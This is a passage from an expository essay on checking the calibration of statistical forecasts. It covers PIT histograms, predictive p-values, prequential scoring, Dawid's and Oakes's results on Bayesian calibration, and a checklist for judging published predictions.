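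Hill's assumption is stronger than exchangeability. Exchangeability implies that, before anyone sees the data, the next observation is equally likely to take any rank. Hill assumes that this remains true once the values are known. If two of the waits were 5.00 and 5.01 minutes, the rule would give the gap between them the same 9.1 per cent probability as every other gap. Few people would accept that probability for such a narrow gap, although the rule's frequencies are still right across repeated samples.

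The bounds are wider when observations are *censored*, meaning known only to lie within some range, as when a patient falls ill at an unknown time between two clinic visits. Loots and Coolen show that exchangeability alone then supports only the bounds found by considering every position each observation could take within its range. They get narrower bounds by adding an assumption about how the censored observations share their probability. These narrower bounds were well calibrated in simulated inspection schemes, but the assumption does not follow from exchangeability when the ranges partly overlap.

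Neither Hill's rule nor conformal prediction can replace a model family for rare extremes. Ten waits are too few to give a finite upper limit that the next wait is guaranteed to exceed at most 1 per cent of the time. That takes at least 99 observations, and a finite 200-year level takes 199 years of annual maxima from an unchanging climate. An engineer with 50 years of records therefore has to assume a family to get a finite estimate, but has almost no data from the tail, where the assumption matters most.

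## Checking calibration against outcomes

An engineer who has had to assume a distribution family will want to check the resulting forecast against outcomes. This is practical for daily rain forecasts, because the forecaster soon has hundreds of outcomes to compare with the stated probabilities, but it is hardly practical for a 200-year flood level computed from 50 years of records.

### Coverage is a property of the method

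Coverage is an average over all the data sets the process could have produced, but the forecaster has only one. Jewson and colleagues point out that the true exceedance probability for that one data set depends on the unknown parameters.

In the waiting-time example, the next wait exceeds the fitted 99% point of 23.0 minutes with probability e^(−23.0/μ). The 90% confidence interval for μ runs from 3.2 to 9.2 minutes, so the 90% interval for this probability runs from 0.07% to 8.2%.

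Correcting the 99% point to make its coverage exact does not remove this uncertainty. Over repeated samples of ten waits, the true probability of exceeding the corrected point averages exactly 1 per cent, but it is below 0.5 per cent in 58 per cent of samples and above 2 per cent in 14 per cent. The forecaster cannot tell which kind of sample they have.

Checking a single threshold against many outcomes is therefore a poor test of the method that produced it. Suppose the next 10,000 waits exceed a corrected threshold 3 per cent of the time. That threshold was too low, but an exactly calibrated method produces one at least that low in about 8 per cent of samples. Testing the method requires many data sets, each with its own forecast and outcome. Simulation can supply any number of these, but only from processes that the researcher has chosen.

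### Rare events take centuries to check

Suppose, as in the simulations, that a forecaster fits a GEV to 50 annual maxima and claims a return period of 200 years for a level whose true return period is 89 years. How many independent years of data would it take to tell the two apart?

Let p₀ = 1/200 be the claimed probability and p₁ = 1/89 the true one. In N years, the number of exceedances has mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)), and for large N it is roughly normal. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level rejects the claim if the count is more than 1.645 standard deviations above Np₀. To have an 80 per cent chance of rejecting it when p₁ is true, that cut-off must lie 0.842 standard deviations below Np₁. Solving for N gives

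N = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The two terms in the numerator are 0.116 and 0.089, and the denominator is 0.00624. The ratio is 32.8, and squaring it shows that the test needs about 1,080 years of data. The expected count over that period is about 5 if the claim is right and 12 if it is wrong. The normal approximation is rough for such small counts, but an exact calculation gives a similar answer. Rejecting the claim after ten or more exceedances in 1,078 years has a false alarm rate of just under 5 per cent and a 77 per cent chance of detecting the error.

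Fifty more years of records would give little evidence about whether the claim is right. The chance of no exceedance in that time is 78 per cent if the claim is right and 57 per cent if it is wrong. Rejecting the claim would take at least two exceedances, and the chance of getting them is only 11 per cent even at the true rate. Fifty years without an exceedance would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only probabilities above 5.8 per cent a year.

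Checking a less extreme level takes even longer, because the relative error shrinks faster than the number of exceedances grows. In the same simulations, the nominal 100-year level was really a 59-year level, an error that would take about 1,540 years to detect. The nominal 50-year level was really a 36-year level, which would take about 2,250 years to detect. For a normal distribution, the nominal 200-year level is really a 135-year level, and detecting that error would take about 6,100 years.

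Outcomes from different places can be pooled. An agency with 1,100 river gauges could fit a forecast at each and count how many exceed their 200-year levels next year. This also avoids the problem of the single data set, because it averages over real data sets instead of imaginary ones. The same count can include forecasts of rainfall, temperature and insurance losses, because each forecast states a probability, which has no units.

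Pooling gauges is difficult because their outcomes are not independent, since one storm can flood a hundred rivers. If the exceedances at any two of N gauges have correlation ρ, the N gauges provide only about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 1,100 gauges provide about as much as 92 independent ones. Hamill, a meteorologist who studied such checks, warns that formal tests require cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent.

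### The probability integral transform

Counting exceedances of one level ignores where the other outcomes fell. The *probability integral transform* (PIT) uses all of them. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome that then occurred:

p = F(y)

Here F is the forecast's distribution function. Under the fitted waiting-time distribution, a wait of 5 minutes has a PIT value of 0.63, and a wait of 23 minutes has a PIT value of 0.99. If F is continuous and is the true distribution, the PIT value is uniform between 0 and 1, because the outcome falls below the forecast's 30% point 30% of the time, and the same holds at every other level. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) traces the idea back to 1933.

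Forecasters usually plot the values as a histogram with 10 or 20 bars. A U shape often means that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump often means that they are too wide, and a slope often means that they are biased. Weather centres produce an *ensemble*, a set of simulated futures, and plot the rank of the outcome among them, which is an equivalent check.

The plug-in's error is hard to see in such a plot. If each exponential forecast is based on ten waits and the plot has ten bars, the top bar would contain 12.6 per cent of the outcomes instead of 10, and the bottom bar 9.95 per cent. Detecting the excess in the top bar takes about 900 forecasts, with the same error rates as before.

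### Data used for fitting look too regular

The observations used to fit the model are unreliable as extra test outcomes, because fitting pulls the distribution towards them and makes them agree with it too well.

The effect is easiest to see in a normal distribution with known variance. The difference between a new outcome and the sample mean ȳ has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). For an observation in the sample, the variance is only σ²(1 − 1/n), because ȳ includes that observation. The next table shows the percentage of outcomes that fall outside the stated range when the forecaster fits the model to ten observations by maximum likelihood.

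| Forecast and range | Nominal | Data used for fitting | New outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance known, outside the 95% interval | 5 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Normal, both parameters estimated, outside the 95% interval | 5 | 4.1 | 11.0 |
| Exponential, above the 99% point | 1 | 0.39 | 2.26 |

In every row, the forecast is too narrow for new outcomes, and the fitting data make it look too wide.

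The problem is worse in the tail. When the forecaster estimates both parameters of a normal distribution, no observation in the sample can lie more than √(n − 1) fitted standard deviations from the fitted mean. For ten observations that limit is 3, and the fitted 99.9% point is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. No observation in the sample can therefore exceed that point, although about 1 per cent of new outcomes do.

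Ordinary goodness-of-fit tests do not account for this effect. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of the PIT values and the uniform distribution. In large samples, its standard 5 per cent cut-off is 1.36/√n, which is correct if the forecaster specified the distribution in advance. In 1967 Hubert Lilliefors simulated the test for a normal distribution with estimated mean and variance, and found that the cut-off should be about 0.89/√n. In the standard table, a gap that large has a 41 per cent probability of arising by chance, so a forecaster who uses that table after estimating the parameters will hardly ever reject the normal family.

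James Durbin worked out the large-sample theory in 1973. The right cut-off depends on the family, and for families with a free shape parameter it generally also depends on the unknown parameters. With the right cut-off, the test is valid, but it checks only whether the family is plausible. A plug-in forecast can be too narrow even when the family is exactly right.

### The dispute over predictive p-values

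A more general way to check a model is to pick a feature of the data, T, and compute the probability that data from the model would have a value of T at least as large as the observed one. That probability is a *p-value*. If the model has unknown parameters, the *plug-in p-value* sets them to their fitted values, while the *posterior predictive p-value* averages over their posterior distribution.

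In *P Values for Composite Null Models* (2000), Bayarri and Berger argue that a p-value should be uniformly distributed when the model is true, since otherwise a p-value of 0.05 means something different in every problem. They object that the posterior predictive p-value uses the data twice, once to fit the parameters and once to compute the tail probability.

One of their examples shows how much this can matter. The model is a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance, and T is the distance of the sample mean from zero. Suppose the data are 9, 9, 11 and 11, which plainly do not have mean zero. The fitted standard deviation is 10.05, because the large values that are inconsistent with a mean of zero also inflate the estimated variance. The plug-in p-value is 4.7 per cent and the posterior predictive p-value, with the usual default prior, is 11.7 per cent, whereas an ordinary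 t test gives 0.04 per cent. With four observations, the plug-in p-value can never fall below 4.6 per cent, however far the data are from zero, and the posterior predictive p-value can never fall below 11.6 per cent.

Averaging over the parameters, which helps a forecast by widening it, makes this already insensitive check less sensitive.

Bayarri and Berger propose two alternatives. The *partial posterior predictive* p-value removes the information in T from the data before averaging over the parameters. The *conditional predictive* p-value bases the averaging on an estimate computed from the information left in the data once T is known. In this example, both reduce to the t test. *Asymptotic Distribution of P Values in Composite Null Models* (Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura, 2000) shows that, in large samples, the plug-in and posterior predictive p-values cluster too closely around one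 half whenever the typical value of T depends on the parameters, and that the posterior predictive p-value is the worse of the two. Both of Bayarri and Berger's alternatives are uniform in the limit.

The statistician Andrew Gelman disputes the charge of double use. He argues that a posterior predictive p-value is a valid posterior probability whether or not it is uniformly distributed. It is the probability that a repeat of the experiment would produce a larger T, given the model and the data. I think his interpretation is right. But people run model checks to find problems, and nobody would suspect one from a figure of 11.7 per cent for those four measurements.

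### Holding data out

Bayarri and Berger's *Rejoinder* (2000) reports Michael Evans's view that the only way to avoid using the data twice is to split them into two independent parts, one for fitting the model and one for testing it. Splitting does remove the excessive regularity, because the model was not fitted to the held-out outcomes.

Holding out data for testing has serious drawbacks when data are scarce. If a forecaster fits the model to five of the ten waits and tests it on the other five, the next wait exceeds the nominal 99% point 3.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a forecast fitted to all ten. The forecaster is therefore testing a worse forecast than the one they will publish, and five outcomes are far too few to check the calibration of even the worse forecast.

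*Cross-validation* loses less data. In the leave-one-out form, the forecaster predicts each wait from the other nine, which gives ten test outcomes. The exceedance rate is 2.4 per cent, close to the true figure for the full sample. However, each wait helps predict all the others, so the ten results are not independent. The tutorial summary *Prequential Analysis* (2008) calls the resulting optimism "indirect substitution bias".

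### A flat histogram can hide large errors

A flat PIT histogram does not establish that the forecasts are right, even with plenty of independent, held-out outcomes. In *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), Hamill described a forecaster who is wrong every time and still produces an almost perfectly flat histogram.

Gneiting and colleagues turned Hamill's example into a simulation. Each day, the weather has a state μ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. Hamill's forecaster knows μ but assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One always forecasts half a unit too high, another half a unit too low, and the third centres the forecast on μ but uses a variance of 1.69.

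Outcomes should exceed a forecast's 95% point 5 per cent of the time. They exceed it 1.6 per cent of the time for the high and cautious students and 12.6 per cent for the low student. The three rates average 5.3 per cent. Across all levels, the average is within 0.32 percentage points of the nominal value, a gap too small to see in a histogram. The relative error is still large in the far tail, where outcomes exceed the nominal 99.9% point 0.17 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent.

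Gneiting and colleagues compared this forecaster with three others over 10,000 days. The ideal forecaster issues the true distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and issues the same long-run distribution every day, with mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused forecaster issues an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it shifted one unit up or down at random.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals, per cent | Average width of 90% intervals | Average log score |
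|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0 | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Hamill's | 89.5 | 3.62 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 90.1 | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7 | 4.65 | 1.75 |

All four histograms look flat, so calibration in this sense cannot separate the forecasters. They differ in *sharpness*, which is how concentrated their forecasts are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend choosing the sharpest calibrated forecasts. A proper scoring rule rewards both qualities, and the log score ranks the ideal forecaster first.

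They also suggest comparing the average of the forecast distributions with the distribution of the outcomes. This exposes Hamill's forecaster and the unfocused one, whose average forecasts are too spread out, but not the climatological forecaster, whose single forecast matches the long-run distribution exactly.

The same problems occur with real forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues tested 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. The 90 per cent intervals from a standard time-series model covered 90.4 per cent of outcomes, but its 50 per cent intervals covered 55.6 per cent, so a check of the 90 per cent intervals alone would have missed the miscalibration.

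*Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (Dirkson and Buehner, 2025) reports that weather centres still often rely on rank histograms and on comparing the ensemble's spread with its average error. Forecasts can pass both checks even when they vary too much from day to day. For instance, suppose each forecast is normal with mean m and variance 0.4, where m is standard normal across days, and the outcome is normal with mean 0.8m and variance 0.36. The forecast error then has variance 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, matching the forecast variance, and the PIT histogram is flat. But when m is 2, the outcome falls below the forecast's 5% point 14% of the time and above its 95% point only 0.8% of the time.

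One remedy is to sort the forecasts by conditions known beforehand, such as whether m is high or low, and check each group separately, though each group then has fewer outcomes. Dirkson and Buehner prefer to compare the long-run mean and variance of the forecasts directly with those of the outcomes, and to compare how strongly ensemble members correlate with each other and with the truth.

A U-shaped histogram can also be misread. Hamill points out that it may come from biases that vary with conditions, though people usually read it as a lack of spread. In that case, widening every forecast may improve the histogram but make the forecasts worse. So a U shape alone does not show that a forecaster has neglected parameter uncertainty.

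### Scoring one step at a time

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed a way of assessing forecasts that he called *prequential*, from "predictive" and "sequential". The forecaster uses the first n observations to predict the next one, scores the prediction when that observation arrives, adds the observation to the data and repeats. Gneiting and colleagues describe the underlying principle as judging forecasts only by comparing them with the outcomes, regardless of how they were produced.

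Forecasting each outcome using only earlier outcomes avoids the indirect bias of cross-validation, where two observations can each contribute to the other's forecast. It also uses almost all the data for both fitting and testing. *Prequential Analysis* recommends this method even for data with no natural order.

If the forecasts match the true process, the PIT values of one-step forecasts are independent as well as uniform, so forecasters can test for independence too. *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC* (Mitchell and Hall, 2005) describes a common test by Berkowitz. The test converts each PIT value to the matching point of a standard normal distribution, then checks jointly whether the converted values have mean 0, have variance 1 and are each unrelated to the one before. Because it checks only these three properties, it can miss errors in the shape of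 the tails.

Independence does not hold for longer horizons. The Bank of England publishes a distribution for inflation every quarter, so its year-ahead forecasts overlap and one surprise affects several of them. When Mitchell and Hall wrote, the Bank had published these distributions for ten years, which gave about 40 outcomes. A calibrated forecaster would expect 0.4 of them to fall beyond a 99% point.

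For waiting times, the prequential method turns coverage into something observable. Let Sₙ be the sum of the first n waits. The exactly corrected forecast gives a wait at least as long as the one that then occurs the probability

(Sₙ / Sₙ₊₁)ⁿ

If the waits are exponential, these values are uniform and independent from one forecast to the next, whatever the true mean is. The forecaster's stated probabilities therefore match the frequencies along one real sequence of waits, without relying on hypothetical repeated samples.

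The method still reveals little about the plug-in's error, because the error shrinks as the sequence grows. Suppose a forecaster predicts the 11th wait, then the 12th, and so on up to the 101st. If the plug-in were calibrated, the expected number of these 91 waits above their 99% points would be 0.91, but it is actually 1.18. The corrected forecast's expected advantage in total log score is only 0.10, about a quarter of the typical chance variation in that difference. To detect the small-sample error, a forecaster needs many short sequences rather than one long one.

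### Whether Bayesians do better

Bayes's rule already accounts for parameter uncertainty, so a Bayesian might hope to avoid these checks. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a Bayesian must expect to be calibrated, a result he found troubling.

He considered a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain each day and learns the outcome before forecasting again. The forecaster is *coherent*, meaning that all the forecasts come from one joint probability distribution over everything that might happen. Someone then selects an endless series of test days by any rule that uses only information available the day before. Up to day k, let pₖ be the proportion of the selected days with rain and πₖ the average forecast for them. By the forecaster's own distribution, the probability is 1 that

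pₖ − πₖ → 0

The proof relies on the forecaster's expected error for each forecast being zero, given everything known the day before. The errors therefore don't tend to build up in either direction, and their average approaches zero as the number of days grows. The same argument applies to the days with forecasts near 30 per cent, so the forecaster expects rain on about 30 per cent of them.

The forecaster must keep this confidence whatever happens. Suppose he also gives a median for each day's maximum temperature. By his own distribution, each maximum is equally likely to fall above or below its median, independent of the days before. If 80 of the first 100 are above, he must regard it as a coincidence with a probability of about one in 1.8 billion. It would be incoherent for him to conclude that his medians are too low and raise them, because his distribution already specified how he would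 respond to every possible record.

Dawid thought people should take such evidence seriously. He wrote that his confidence in the universal applicability of coherence was "shaken", and that forecasters should treat their own distribution like statistical software, changing or replacing it when it fails.

In a comment printed with the paper, Joseph Kadane defended coherence as a very mild requirement. He noted that someone who is certain it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no even-numbered day is coherent, though he would expect their forecasts to fail before long. He also argued that no finite record can contradict a statement about an infinite one, and that nobody could specify in advance a response to every possible discovery. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, add that the result depends on feedback. A forecaster who does not learn the earlier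 outcomes expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard those events as independent.

Dawid's theorem is more useful in practice when the forecaster uses a model family. If the family contains the true process, the prior gives weight to all its members, and the data are enough to identify the right one, the forecasts become calibrated in the long run. But forecasts that match the overall frequency of an event are only weak evidence that the family is right. Suppose it rains on 70 per cent of days after a wet day and 30 per cent of days after a dry one. A forecaster who treats days as independent will settle on 50 per cent, and it will rain half of the time. The error appears when we check only the days after rain, on which the forecast is still 50 per cent but it rains 70 per cent of the time.

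Dawid left open whether some coherent distribution might be calibrated against every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none is. For any forecaster, suppose the true probability of rain depends on the forecast x. If x is at most ½, the true probability is x + ½, and otherwise it is 1 − x. Then it rains on 80 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast and on 20 per cent of the days with an 80 per cent forecast. No forecast equals the true probability, so the forecaster is never calibrated.

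Weather does not react to forecasts in this way, so the result gives no reason to distrust a rain forecast. The construction also defeats any rule that announces one definite probability each day, including a frequentist one. Oakes rules out a guarantee of calibration that holds without assumptions about the process.

Long-run results also don't show what happens in a small sample. Suppose a Bayesian forecasts exponential waits using a prior equivalent to 20 earlier waits that averaged 2 minutes, when the true mean is 5 minutes. The table below shows the percentage of cases in which the next wait exceeds the forecast's 99th percentile.

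| Waits observed | Bayesian with this prior | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

The Bayesian average widens the forecast but centres it in the wrong place, and it takes a great many waits to outweigh the prior. If the true means of many such problems followed this prior, the average rate across them would be exactly 1 per cent. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the documentation for the statistical program Stan, describes this kind of calibration, in which the simulated parameters come from the prior. Checking for it is useful for testing software, but cannot show that the prior is good.

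### An exchange on LessWrong

*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, uses these results to argue against the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The author takes him to hold that any good method of reasoning works by approximating an ideal Bayesian. The author values calibration and convergence on the truth above coherence, and notes that every Bayesian expects to be calibrated, "even the horrifically wrong ones". The author therefore prefers methods that guarantee coverage, such as conformal prediction. Some people object that repetitions of the same experiment are imaginary. The author replies that one can instead ask whether about 95 per cent of all the intervals that anyone labels 95 per cent contain the truth.

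One commenter asks why a prior that captures everything a person knows should be far from the truth. The commenter considers a bad prior a misuse of the method, like running frequentist tests until one comes out significant. The author answers that nothing guarantees that honest beliefs are close to the truth, and that assuming they are means assuming the conclusion. Another commenter, a practising Bayesian, argues that any function of the data counts as a frequentist estimator, whereas Bayes's rule narrows the choice to a much smaller set that tends to contain sensible methods.

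The waiting times support the commenters on where good methods come from and the author on how to judge them. A Bayesian calculation with a right Haar prior has the coverage guarantee the author wants, though that prior does not describe anyone's knowledge. With an informative prior, coverage depends on whether the information is right, and the commenters' reply offers no way to check this.

*Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* recommends using Bayesian models to construct a procedure and frequentist methods to evaluate it. The evaluation should use realistic situations that are more general than those the Bayesian model assumes. For a forecast with an informative prior, this means simulating the forecast's coverage at parameter values to which the prior assigns low probability, as in the last table.

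### A checklist for a published prediction

1. Find out whether the forecast is a plug-in. A single set of coefficients, or a return level "from the fitted distribution", usually means that it is. A confidence interval printed beside it does not change this.
2. Count the independent observations and the estimated parameters, including the coefficient of every predictor. Then simulate the true exceedance probability for that family and sample size, or look it up, and use it in place of the nominal one.
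3. See whether the data set the level or someone fixed it beforehand. Only in the first case does coverage answer the question.
4. Ask how many families the authors tried and how much the answer changes between the plausible ones. If they report only the best-fitting family, treat the stated range as too narrow.
5. Check whether the test outcomes also went into the fit. If so, good agreement is weak evidence, and a goodness-of-fit test needs cut-offs that allow for estimated parameters.
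6. Multiply the number of independent test outcomes by the nominal probability of the event. If the result is well below five, the test cannot reveal much about that event, even if the forecast did well elsewhere.
7. Look for results within groups that matter, such as high-risk patients or unusually warm years, since opposite errors can cancel in the total.
8. Compare the forecast with a simple one, such as the long-run frequency, using a proper score. A forecast can be calibrated and still add nothing.
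9. For a Bayesian forecast, find the source of the prior and ask for its coverage at parameter values the prior does not favour.
10. Work out whether the decision would change if the event were two or three times as probable as stated. If it would not, the remaining doubts about calibration matter little.
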